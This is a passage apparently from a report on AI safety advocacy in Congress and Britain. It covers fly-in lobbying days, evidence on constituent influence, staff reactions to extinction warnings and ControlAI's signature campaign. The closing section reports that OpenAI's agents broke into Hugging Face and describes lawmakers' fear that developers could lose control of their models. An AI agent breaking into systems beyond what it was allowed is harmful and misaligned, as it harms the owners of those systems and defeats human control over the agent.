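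This history explains why an overworked congressional office accepts a free expert, but it doesn't show that the donor's choice of expert is neutral. The Office of Technology Assessment had a board with members from both parties to guard against bias. A foundation's fellowship has no such board, although the congressional office can refuse a candidate, ignore the fellow's advice or dismiss the fellow.

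Congress could settle much of the argument by paying for its own experts. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who has argued for reviving it, thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million. That is a tiny share of federal spending, but Kosar says voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, and few politicians are willing to tell them otherwise.

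## Fly-in days for students and volunteers

A congressional office that has no time for a lobbyist will often meet a constituent, and fly-ins make use of this. Organisers bring supporters from many districts to Washington, train them, and book them meetings with the offices of their own representative and senators, where they all make the same request. Encode says it has run such trips, CAIP planned a large one for autumn 2025, and PauseAI US held one in April 2026. Only the PauseAI US event has a detailed public record.

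### From recruitment to follow-up

Where volunteers live matters more to organisers than how many come. Ten volunteers from one district can visit three offices as constituents, while ten from different states can visit 30. Some trips also send people to offices that don't represent them. In spring 2025, 25 students and one postdoctoral researcher from MIT visited 66 offices in two days to argue for science funding, according to MIT (2025). The offices covered 35 states, so some of the 26 visitors must have spoken to offices outside their home states.

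Scheduling takes the longest, because organisers can't write to an office until they know which of its constituents are coming. PauseAI US closed the first round of applications for its April event on 20 February, seven weeks ahead, which left just enough time for the four to six weeks it allows between requesting a meeting and holding it. Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, then arranged meetings for at least 60 people, not counting those who cancelled.

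Training usually comes right before the visits, when everyone is in the same city. Amnesty International USA (2026) brought more than 100 students from 34 states to Congress on 9 March 2026. It trained them on two issues, a bill on immigrant detention and accountability for US maritime strikes in Latin America. Two issues are probably as many as a beginner can explain in a short meeting. When everyone makes the same request, the organisers can also compare how different offices answered it.

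On the day, volunteers split into small teams. The constituent in each team says where she lives and why she came, and someone with more experience can take the technical questions. Afterwards, one of them writes down who they met, what the staffer asked and what anyone promised. These notes matter more than they would for a professional lobbyist, who can return to the office the next week. The organisers use them to decide which offices to visit again. The volunteer sends a thank-you email, answers any questions and may visit the district office. One local organiser in PauseAI US followed up with his representative's office for weeks until the office changed its mind.

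### Why an office makes time for constituents

One House scheduler told the Congressional Management Foundation that "constituents from our district take top priority over any other type of request", as Roll Call reported. They get priority because, unlike a lobbyist from another state, they can vote against the member and tell their neighbours why. Their visit also shows the office that at least one voter cares enough about AI to cross the country.

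A visit stands out partly because congressional offices receive so many messages. Michael Neblo (2025), a political scientist, told a House panel in December 2025 that about 22 per cent of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He thought the true share was about one in seven, since people exaggerate their civic activity and active citizens are more likely to answer such surveys. An average House district has roughly 600,000 adults, so one in seven would be about 85,000 people a year. Even if many of them write to a senator instead, an office with 14 staffers can't give each message much thought, whereas a visitor gets at least 15 minutes of attention.

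Green-Lowe found that congressional offices paid more attention to CAIP's message when they heard it from their own constituents. But constituents did not necessarily get to meet more senior people. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment with an advocacy group that was seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices for its local members. All the prospective visitors had given money to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this only to a randomly chosen set of offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew it would be meeting donors. Volunteers who come simply as worried constituents should expect to meet a legislative assistant.

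### Whether visits change a member's position

Most claims about the power of constituent visits go back to the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. Its researchers asked staffers how much influence various kinds of contact might have on a member who had not reached a firm decision. In 2004, 99 per cent of respondents said in-person visits from constituents would have "some" or "a lot" of influence, as did 97 per cent in 2010 and 94 per cent in 2015 (Congressional Management Foundation, 2017). The foundation also said that staff thought constituents had far more influence than lobbyists over undecided members. A chart of 14 kinds of contact, reproduced by NADO (2014), an association of regional development organisations, lists constituent visits first, a lobbyist's visit seventh and form faxes last.

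Staffers were giving an opinion about a hypothetical member, not reporting how anyone had voted. They also had a reason to rank voters above lobbyists, since few people who work for a politician would want to say that lobbyists matter more. Counting answers of "some" and "a lot" together makes nearly any personal contact look powerful. The samples were also small. Roll Call's *Report Shows 'Untapped Power' of Constituent Advocacy* (2017) describes nine surveys of staff and four of citizen advocates between 2004 and 2016, with a little over 1,200 responses in total, an average of fewer than 100 per survey.

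The foundation knows Congress well. Fitch notes in *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* that he and his two co-authors are former congressional staffers. But the report's sponsors were the American Society of Association Executives, many of whose members organise fly-ins, and Broadnet, which sells telephone town halls. Both benefit if people believe that contacting Congress works. The surveys may still be right, but the sponsors' interest is a reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

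Experiments in state legislatures provide some evidence that messages from the public can affect how legislators vote. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan worked with groups campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. He randomly chose which legislators would get emails from the groups' supporters, and those legislators were more likely to vote as the campaign wanted. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan, in which constituents phoned randomly chosen state legislators about a bill against school bullying. The calls raised the chance of a vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

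These experiments are better evidence than a survey because the legislators nobody contacted show what would have happened anyway. But the results don't transfer easily to AI. State legislators have fewer staff and hear from fewer people than members of Congress, and the experiments concerned familiar subjects and bills that were about to get a vote. A volunteer who asks a House member to support a treaty that nobody has drafted is asking for something harder, when there is no vote to influence. Her visit is more likely to affect whether the office pays attention to AI at all.

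### Encode's change from students to staff

Encode once had a large network of volunteers, which is what a fly-in needs most. It said on an older version of its website that it hosted "weeks of action" in Washington, during which it lobbied on Capitol Hill. It did not publish the dates, the number of participants or the offices they visited, and no outside account gives these details, so these may have been large trips or a few students visiting offices.

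Encode described itself at different times as 600 students from 40 countries and 900 young members in 30 countries, but members abroad have no representative in Congress, and many of the American members were in high school and too young to vote. Some of the network's work was also outside Washington. In an interview with EFF (2024), a digital rights group, the leader of the North Carolina chapter described workshops, policy memos, and lobbying of state and city officials.

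Encode also held an event on Capitol Hill about sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent. The speakers included Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Dick Durbin and Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, along with Francesca Mani, a victim of such deepfakes. Encode used the event to promote two bills, the Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. It has not published the date or attendance, but the event was on its website by February 2025. Unlike a fly-in, which sends dozens of people to dozens of offices, this event brought one victim together with three senators.

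By 2026 Encode had largely stopped relying on student volunteers as its main source of influence. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, gave her reasons in late May in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She said Encode could get many people in a particular state to act or to call their members of Congress, but building such networks was very hard. Turning the work of unpaid high school and college students into political results was even harder, and she concluded that the benefits did not justify the effort.

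Her second reason applies to every group that brings volunteers to Congress. She did not think she could honestly claim to speak for the public, because people's views on AI are varied and often half-formed. Encode now looks for organisations that already have a settled view on one issue and lets them speak for themselves. They include mothers whose children died after using AI companions, musicians and actors who fear voice cloning, and conservative family groups. One of her colleagues runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies.

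Revanur gave no figures for what the student network cost or achieved, so nobody else can check her comparison, and she runs the organisation that replaced it. Her comparison is also based on teenagers, and adults might have been more effective. A mother who has lost a child, for example, needs little training to hold a staffer's attention. An established group can also find constituents in districts where Encode has nobody.

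The new method has its own drawbacks. Qureshi, who conducted the interview, asked whether a broad coalition would end up supporting only what everyone could accept. Revanur said the concern was fair and that allies unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. A broad coalition is therefore better suited to stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws than to winning a treaty on superintelligence, which many of these allies have no particular reason to want. Partners also ask for favours in return. When one wants support for a child safety bill, Encode's general counsel first examines how the bill would affect free speech.

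### CAIP's unfinished network

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started building a student network just as Encode was moving away from its own. According to CAIP's *Policy Advocacy Network*, the aim was to train future AI developers and researchers as advocates. Each student group was to build a demonstration of an AI danger and show it to policymakers, as some groups did at the Rayburn exhibition. The network's 25 groups had more than 150 members in total, or about six each.

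The universities were in 17 states, including Republican ones such as Utah, Kentucky and South Dakota. This spread could have been useful because Dakota State University, for example, gave CAIP a link to John Thune of South Dakota, who had become Senate majority leader that January. A student who votes at her parents' address could also have visited the offices for that district instead of her university's.

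Green-Lowe wanted hundreds of volunteers for the day of action that CAIP was planning when it closed. With about 150 students, he would also have needed many recruits from the professional associations. There is no sign that another group held it instead.

The network's web page cited a poll in which 58 per cent of Americans worried that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 21 per cent worried that it would go too far. CAIP wanted Congress to hear from that majority. Students from AI safety clubs were an odd choice to represent it, because they knew far more about AI than most of those polled and probably worried about different things. They could truthfully tell a staffer that they lived in the state and were frightened, and that a poll suggested many others also wanted stricter rules. Revanur's objection applies to any claim beyond those.

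### PauseCon, 11 to 14 April 2026

PauseAI US described PauseCon as its first national conference on grassroots lobbying. An earlier PauseCon, held in London in June 2025 on behalf of the global PauseAI organisation, had attracted about 60 volunteers from around the world, according to PauseAI UK. The Washington event opened informally on Saturday, with training on Sunday and meetings and a protest at the Capitol on Monday. Tuesday was for meetings that did not fit into Monday.

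During the training, local organisers from places as far apart as New York, Boise and Anchorage described what had worked for them. One had gone to a music festival to talk to people waiting in line, and others in the room began planning to copy him. The lobbying workshop told volunteers to be polite, obey the law and say openly what they feared. They received a set of requests for their meetings:

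- All offices: support an international treaty, with China as well as the United States, to halt frontier AI development, and have the member acknowledge publicly that AI could cause human extinction.
- Offices that wanted something more moderate: support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require government testing of the most advanced systems.
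- Members of the foreign affairs, foreign relations and China committees: hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty.
- Members of the commerce committees: hold a hearing on extinction risk and regulation at home. Those in the Senate could also help to get the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which had stalled in their committee, to a vote.

Volunteers also learned a short case for the treaty. China had said it did not want to lose control of AI either, and the United States and the Soviet Union had made agreements during the Cold War. Inspectors could check compliance because the supply chain for advanced chips has only a few key suppliers. Polls and public statements showed wide support.

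A treaty is an odd request to make of a House office, because the president negotiates treaties and only the Senate votes on them. A representative can do little more than speak in favour of one. The request for a public statement was more practical, since any member can make one without waiting for a committee. Supporting the bill was a conventional option for offices, and PauseAI US thought the bill good enough to spend some of its limited lobbying budget on it.

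The attendance figures come from the organisers. De Simone wrote in *A future worth fighting for* that "dozens" of advocates from 18 states met with their representatives' offices, and that close to 100 people attended the protest. PauseAI US has not published the number of offices visited. The volunteers could have visited at most 96 as constituents: those of the 36 senators from 18 states, plus 60 representatives if all 60 volunteers came from different districts. The number was probably well below that, because some volunteers must have shared a district and not every office gave them an appointment. Volunteers without an appointment dropped in to leave papers and ask for a contact.

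### One participant's meetings

One participant from New Jersey published a long account of the trip. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but he attended in a personal capacity. On Monday he went with a constituent to Representative Rob Menendez's office and let the constituent lead. He and several others then tried Senator Cory Booker's office, where nobody was free, and left with contact details. On Tuesday his group met a staffer for Senator Andy Kim, then hurried across Capitol Hill to meet two staffers for Representative Donald Norcross, whose office had moved the appointment forward.

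His last meeting was with the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso, Texas. He and De Simone went on behalf of a constituent who could not attend. Escobar had planned to meet with them, but she had to vote and only stopped in briefly to say hello. The participant explained the danger and De Simone explained the policy. This worked so well that the meeting may have been his favourite of the trip. He thought he could have managed the whole script alone but preferred to share it.

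He found it hard to tell how the meetings had gone, since being polite to everyone is part of a staffer's job. He still thought they had made progress. One staffer asked how soon he expected dangerous AI to arrive, and another asked about the group's dealings with AI companies. Two other volunteers from New Jersey left their representative's office with a possible way to reach at least two more offices. But all the members whose offices he visited were Democrats, so they could do little about hearings in Republican-controlled committees.

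This is one enthusiastic person's account, and his job had prepared him for questions that would stump most volunteers. It is still useful because he recorded the empty office and the missed congresswoman as well as the good conversations. His main regret was that he had learned nothing about arranging meetings, which he suspected was one of the hardest steps. Volunteers who don't learn this still depend on De Simone to arrange their next meeting.

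### Nervous speakers, mixed messages and the protest

One day of training can't prepare a newcomer for every question about AI or foreign policy, but this may matter less than organisers fear, since staffers don't expect constituents to be experts. At PauseCon, one young man went into his representative's office with a shaking voice and came out delighted. Volunteers get into trouble mainly when they guess at an answer instead of promising to find out. Pairing a volunteer with a specialist helps only if the specialist doesn't take over. In the Escobar meeting, two people who worked on AI for a living spoke for an absent voter. The office didn't hear from the voter, though it may have had better answers than the voter could have given.

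Mixed messages are harder to prevent. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a guest speaker at the workshop, advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", which implies Senate ratification. The participant thought this was good advice for a think tank but needlessly technical for a constituent. Volunteers also heard different opinions of the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which some people at the event called a solid bill and others called a way to send a message. When the staffer asked about AI companies, the official answer was that PauseAI US did not work with them, but the participant gave a fuller answer based on conversations he had had elsewhere. Staff who hear two versions in one week may wonder which one the group supports.

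The protest raised a different problem, because staffers who heard De Simone's speech there might have received volunteers less warmly at the next day's meetings. Volunteers gathered on the Capitol's west lawn from four to six on Monday afternoon, with a police permit, while others were still finishing their meetings. PauseAI's announcement had promised a respectful event, but De Simone, who had spent weeks asking congressional offices for appointments, asked the crowd what right the government had to "plug their ears with industry money".

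Few staffers probably heard it. The participant noticed little interest from outside the crowd and supposed that people in Washington see too many protests to pay attention. He valued the protest for bringing the volunteers together, which may help keep them active after they go home. A critic in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* thinks protests about future superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people for now, and the crowd of about 100 is consistent with that view.

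Other campaigns also combine a public event with visits to lawmakers. Duffy reports in *‘Big Tech or families?’* that about 60 parents who said technology platforms had harmed or killed their children planned to hold a vigil on the same lawn and meet lawmakers the same month. A vigil is less likely than an angry speech to spoil a meeting the next morning. PauseAI US could also have held its protest after Tuesday's last appointment, though some volunteers would then have had to stay longer.

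Travel makes fly-in days expensive, and visits closer to home may be nearly as influential. In *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill*, 94 per cent of congressional staff said a constituent's visit to a district or state office would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided member, compared with 97 per cent for a visit to Washington. District staff can at least pass on a concern, and a volunteer can go back every month without buying a plane ticket.

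Humans in Control, a group founded in January 2026, is organising mainly outside Washington. It plans a day of action for 14 November, when volunteers across the country will give talks on AI risks in their own towns. Its main target is the 2028 presidential election, so it is looking for volunteers who will keep working for years and lead their own teams. The group admits it is too early to know whether volunteers will stay.

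## How staff react to warnings of catastrophe

Congressional staff rarely say in public what they think when a visitor tells them that AI could kill everyone. Nearly all the evidence about their reactions comes from the visitors, who want donors and volunteers to believe that the meetings are worthwhile. Visitors may also mistake politeness for a good reception, because being pleasant to them is part of a staffer's job. Orpheus, who held 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in 2023, warned that none of them was ever going to call him an idiot or admit to thinking less of AI safety because of him.

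### Signs that mean more than courtesy

A staffer's actions after the meeting are more revealing. She risks nothing by thanking a visitor, but introducing him to a colleague could hurt her reputation slightly if he turns out to be a crank, and sending him a bill that her office is still drafting means trusting him not to leak it. Orpheus received introductions and drafts, though only from a minority of the people he met. García Martínez looks for similar signs in the British Parliament, such as a politician's offer to sponsor an event there. Green-Lowe, who valued repeat meetings with senior staff, also wrote that several offices had approached CAIP for AI safety proposals to add to the annual defence and spending bills.

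These signs can mislead too. A staffer may introduce a visitor to a colleague just to get rid of him, and an office may collect proposals from dozens of groups and use none. Advocates also choose which signs to publish. A public act by the member of Congress is better evidence, because outsiders can check it and an opponent can use it against her at the next election.

A survey of staff would avoid some of these problems, but the closest one was not about warnings of catastrophe. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a research group, reports a CNCT Capitol Pulse poll in which 57 per cent of the House and Senate aides polled wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules rather than a single federal mandate. Aides could give that answer because they fear extinction or because they want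 states to protect children from chatbots.

In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank, reported a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, supported the survey. Congressional offices listen to people like these, so the result may influence staff, but it doesn't show what staff already believe.

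### What visitors heard in 2023

Orpheus found staffers curious, though he had expected ridicule. They told him they had been desperate to learn about AI but had many other things to do. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies built the most advanced systems. Most had no firm opinion on catastrophic risk, but many could easily imagine AI threatening global security. A few said they already worried about something like Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and were glad somebody was working on it.

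About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. The staffers had all answered a mass email about AI, so they were presumably more interested than those who ignored it. The share across Congress was probably lower, unless the offices already leading on AI were too busy to reply. He considered about four staffers both deeply concerned and well placed, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. He saw no pattern in their party or region, though four people are too few to establish one.

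His trip was also unusually well timed. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which he had helped draft, came out during the trip, and he began mentioning it in meetings. Its famous signatories may explain part of the warm reception.

Two years later, many offices still knew little about AI. García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe as saying that in December 2024 at least five offices, including some belonging to members of the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI developers. Two months later he met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply read a language model's reasoning from its internal workings. Staff turnover probably explains some of this. The hundred competing priorities Orpheus describes may explain more, since a staffer who enjoyed one conversation about AI in 2023 had little reason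 to keep studying it.

García Martínez describes more resistance in Britain, perhaps because she pressed the subject of extinction harder than Orpheus did. She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer told her ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones. Someone with that experience finds it hard to believe a later version could escape human control.

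Other people accepted the danger but thought that someone else would deal with it, or that nobody could. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project whose risks were unacceptable. García Martínez asked him or her whether boards always prevent harm. Others pointed out that governments had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet, and doubted that governments could manage something much more powerful. She replied that this was a reason to act before companies release the technology. Her reply works only if the listener thinks Parliament can act in time, which defeatists doubt.

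### Why agreement rarely led to action

Many of the staffers Orpheus met seemed sincerely concerned but had no plans to do anything. He realised that people who believe something threatens human survival seldom conclude that they should work on it themselves. The staffers were glad that he was working on it, but they didn't expect their bosses to join him.

A legislative assistant can believe everything a visitor says about a catastrophe and still sensibly work on something else. Her hours are limited, so she has to consider how much her office could reduce a danger as well as how large the danger is. If her boss sits on none of the relevant committees, a week spent on AI might not change any law, while a week spent on a closed hospital in the district might get it reopened.

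García Martínez makes a similar comparison with a town whose buses don't run often enough. An MP knows whom to call about that and will hear from grateful voters if the service improves. Superintelligence can seem both overwhelming and remote, and a single legislator can't do much about it.

Even an office that was eager to act was unlikely to get a bill passed. In 2023 Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House, so any bill needed support from both parties, and it could fail at many stages. Orpheus left Washington thinking that Congress usually does nothing, for fairly boring reasons. He hoped AI would be an exception because the Senate majority leader had taken up the issue and other governments were organising summits about it.

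He thought his main effect had been to make AI risk a slightly higher personal priority for the staffers. Hearing about it again might raise it further, but nobody has measured whether this happens or how long the effect lasts.

Green-Lowe thought such small changes could eventually matter. CAIP did not expect to pass its model bill in any particular year, but it wanted offices to find its proposals "comfortable, serious, and well-understood" so that Congress would turn to them once public pressure or a disaster made it want to act. He believed the movement had already wasted one such opportunity in spring 2023, when prominent warnings alarmed Congress but AI safety groups had no detailed policy and no lobbyists to promote one.

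The theory is plausible, since legislators in a hurry often use whatever text is available. But it also makes failure hard to recognise, because an office waiting for the right moment looks much the same as one that has forgotten the visit.

### Whether to ask for a halt

The groups mainly disagree about what to ask of people who are polite and curious but unlikely to act. CAIP, ControlAI and PauseAI all told legislators openly that AI might cause human extinction, but they disagreed about whether to ask for a halt to the work that might cause it.

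CAIP found that staff responded with "blank stares" when it proposed a ban or pause on superintelligence research. When it proposed mandatory security audits, they showed respectful interest, and CAIP got further meetings with more senior people and invitations to edit bills. Green-Lowe agreed that a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one. But he saw nothing CAIP could do to bring that about, so he preferred some progress on a modest policy to none on the best one.

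He also thought audits could help the government prepare for a pause. The government had no list of data centres and too few experts to decide which models a pause should cover, so it would need months to start enforcing one. Under CAIP's model bill, officials would have collected the information and hired the experts in advance.

ControlAI thinks legislators can't deal with a problem until it is common knowledge among them, so advocates should describe it in full. The group believes nobody can develop superintelligence safely, so it considers a ban the honest request. García Martínez argues that an advocate who softens the message to avoid upsetting someone loses the chance to persuade that person of the real problem. She is willing to compromise on details. For example, someone campaigning for a price on carbon might accept either a tax or a trading scheme, but should know beforehand which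 parts of the policy are essential.

PauseAI US is more flexible in practice than its name suggests. If an office was reluctant to support a treaty, the group's volunteers at PauseCon could propose the AI Risk Evaluation Act instead.

Much depends on whether an audit law would make a later halt more or less likely. It could give the government the staff and information to impose one, as Green-Lowe hoped, or it could let Congress feel that it had dealt with AI and move on. Both predictions are untested because Congress has not passed such a law.

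The evidence about meetings is also weaker than it sounds. Green-Lowe did not say in how many meetings CAIP had raised a ban, and CAIP did not support a ban. A staffer may respond differently to a visitor who believes in a ban and has practised explaining it. CAIP's experience ended in mid-2025, before the events that made loss of control a familiar subject in Washington.

Orpheus thought the AI policy community in Washington discouraged people from saying what they believed, but he also suspected that some of its members would lose influence if they were completely direct.

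### What British politicians signed

ControlAI has tested its approach most thoroughly in Britain. When it first showed its campaign statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. But by May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed supported the statement, and a year later it had 125 signatories. Their prediction was wrong, which is a good reason for American advocates not to treat a few discouraging conversations as final.

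The statement is milder than ControlAI's wider message. It begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, so a signatory need not claim that extinction is likely. It then praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, without calling for a ban or a pause.

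The British signatures support ControlAI on one half of the dispute, because they show that politicians will sign a warning about extinction. They are much weaker evidence that politicians will support a halt. A frank warning followed by a request for binding rules is close to what CAIP was doing in Washington.

Some evidence on the stronger request comes from Britain. ControlAI then began arguing for a prohibition, and in December 2025 some MPs called for one in debates and newspaper articles. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that touched on superintelligence, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. These politicians went further than the statement required, but they are a small, self-selected part of the 125.

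In 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They are not independent of ControlAI, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft, and the evaluation recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. They disclosed these ties and invited criticism.

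According to its own figures, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting, up from one in three a year earlier. García Martínez says that the first ten or so signatures were the hardest, and that later politicians felt safer signing when they saw trusted colleagues on the list. Some of those she briefed early may also have signed only once the list had grown, which would have raised the later figure even if the briefings had not improved.

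If each meeting was with one politician, 48.5 per cent of 160 would be about 78 signatures, so nearly 50 more would have come from people who signed without a briefing or before theirs began. The evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from ControlAI's subscribers. Many of the others presumably came from ControlAI's own emails or through colleagues, so the briefings may have mattered most for winning early supporters, whose names reassured later signatories.

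ControlAI's campaign compares less well with others if only MPs are counted. MPs have to face voters, and their chamber decides most legislation. Of ControlAI's signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The table uses the evaluation's figures for the four campaigns that are easiest to compare, with monthly rates calculated by simple division.

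| Campaign | Request | Signatories | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | Binding AI regulation | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | A climate and nature bill | 246, of whom 192 MPs | 66 | 2.9 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (from 2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 | 7.3 | 3 to 5 |
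| The Big Ask (from 2005) | A climate change law | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and at less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. The evaluation's main explanation is that the other campaigns had easier subjects. Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and 61 per cent of the public wanted a referendum on Europe before the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu of California, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Signing also meant different things in different campaigns. The Big Ask's MPs only had to sign a parliamentary motion, which is routine and commits them to little.

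This is a fair defence, but it relies on the paper's own grades for how novel and demanding each campaign was, and ControlAI received the highest grade for both. A safer conclusion is that a team of about three people did well with a very unfamiliar subject but did not clearly outperform every earlier campaign.

Backbenchers' signatures are also weak evidence of how the government reacted. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of ControlAI's supporters, proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. The proposed powers resemble those in CAIP's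 model bill, another sign that the two groups' practical requests are closer than one would expect from their arguments.

### Why Congress may respond differently

ControlAI's British team usually spoke to the person who could sign, whereas a visitor to Congress usually speaks to a staffer. The staffer has to persuade the legislative director, who may have to persuade the chief of staff, before the member considers the request. Suppose that half of staffers recommend signing, half of their superiors agree, and one in three members then says yes. Only one meeting in 12 would produce a signature, even though the members were as willing as the British politicians in García Martínez's first year. These numbers are invented, but any extra stage at which someone can say no will reduce the number of signatures.

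ControlAI already has difficulty reaching members of Congress themselves. By May 2026 it had met with staff at more than 90 congressional offices but had briefed only 18 members. A senator with 30 staffers can leave AI to one of them. British MPs typically have only three to five staff, who deal mostly with constituents, so an MP may have to form her own opinion of AI.

British signatories also risked less than members of Congress would by signing a similar statement. Members of the House of Lords, who never face an election, made up about 35 per cent of the people García Martínez briefed. Another 22 per cent were members of the devolved legislatures, which can't pass the national law that the statement requests. Labour MPs could sign it to remind their own government of a promise it had made, but a member of Congress would have no such promise to cite.

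An American member might also attract well-funded opponents. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two new political committees before the 2026 midterm elections to unseat politicians they considered insufficiently supportive of AI. A chief of staff who knows this may advise a member not to sign, even if signing would be harmless in London.

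The British success rate is a poor guide to what an American volunteer should expect from a half-hour meeting with a legislative assistant. The British approach could still work in Washington, where introductions from colleagues could also help.

### From footnotes to a roundtable

Two congressional reports on AI give some idea of how far the warnings had got by the end of 2024. Green-Lowe complained that Congress had spent much of two years on these non-binding reports, and that the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes. He said the footnotes dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. One report came from the House task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, and the other was presumably the Senate report that followed Schumer's closed forums.

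Both reports are public, so his claim is easier to check than an account of a meeting. But it rests on a count of two words, and a report can discuss the loss of human control without using either. He conceded that both reports mentioned terrorists and hostile states using AI to make weapons. His more serious complaint was that neither outlined a law to deal with existential risk.

He also wrote that a few members and many staff had worked hard for a fuller account of catastrophic risk and lost. If so, the footnotes are a poor measure of what individual staffers believed, because a bipartisan report contains what all its negotiators could accept and can easily leave out a view that many aides hold.

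When the House report came out, CAIP's press release, *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024), politely praised Obernolte and Lieu for their leadership and added that developing suitable laws would take more work. Five months later, Green-Lowe described the reports as full of generic discussion. An office that read only the press release could have overestimated CAIP's satisfaction, and CAIP could have made the same mistake about an office's interest after a friendly meeting.

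Some members had expressed concern much earlier. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said he was concerned about "those existential things" but stressed that AI was already sorting job applications and choosing the advertisements people saw. Much like the staff Orpheus heard from, he accepted the danger but had more immediate worries.

By April 2026 members were raising the danger themselves. On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article on the website of Representative Dave Min, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Min, a California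 Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits, and imagined the house on fire in ten years.

The panel only partly confirmed their fears. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill people, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because too little was known about how the models work. Mark Beall also spoke. His organisation, the AI Policy Network, lobbies against uncontrolled superintelligence, but the article reports him warning that the United States could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress ignored national security concerns. He may have raised loss of control as well, but the argument about competition was more likely to appeal to everyone in the room.

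The change since 2024 is easy to exaggerate. Members will sound more alarmed when speaking freely in a discussion than in a report that both parties have edited. The roundtable also shows what members thought, rather than what their staff thought, though a staffer whose boss has asked about human destruction has good reason to accept the next meeting on the subject. Much of the discussion was about other things. For example, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

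### Events and lobbying

Anthropic's recent announcement of Mythos helps explain the mood in April, as many of the members at the roundtable brought up the model's hacking ability. Then, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, reported that by September lawmakers in both parties were proposing AI legislation amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. It linked this concern to the recent cyber incidents. Three years earlier, Orpheus had needed to explain loss of control to staffers as a possibility, but after July a visitor could begin with the Hugging Face break-in.

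Events reach every office at the same time, so if lobbying had caused most of the change, offices that CAIP or another group had visited often should have reacted more strongly to the break-in than similar offices nobody had visited. No group has published such a comparison, but the timing suggests that events were the main cause, because concern rose sharply after the companies' announcements and accidents, not after any particular campaign.

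Lobbying may have had more influence on how members acted on their concern. A frightened member needs a bill to support, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed one for government testing. Green-Lowe had expected a disaster to work this way, but CAIP ran out of money before it could take advantage of one. Kennedy's bill on AI agents and the push for a House select committee show that members can also respond in ways the safety groups did not choose.

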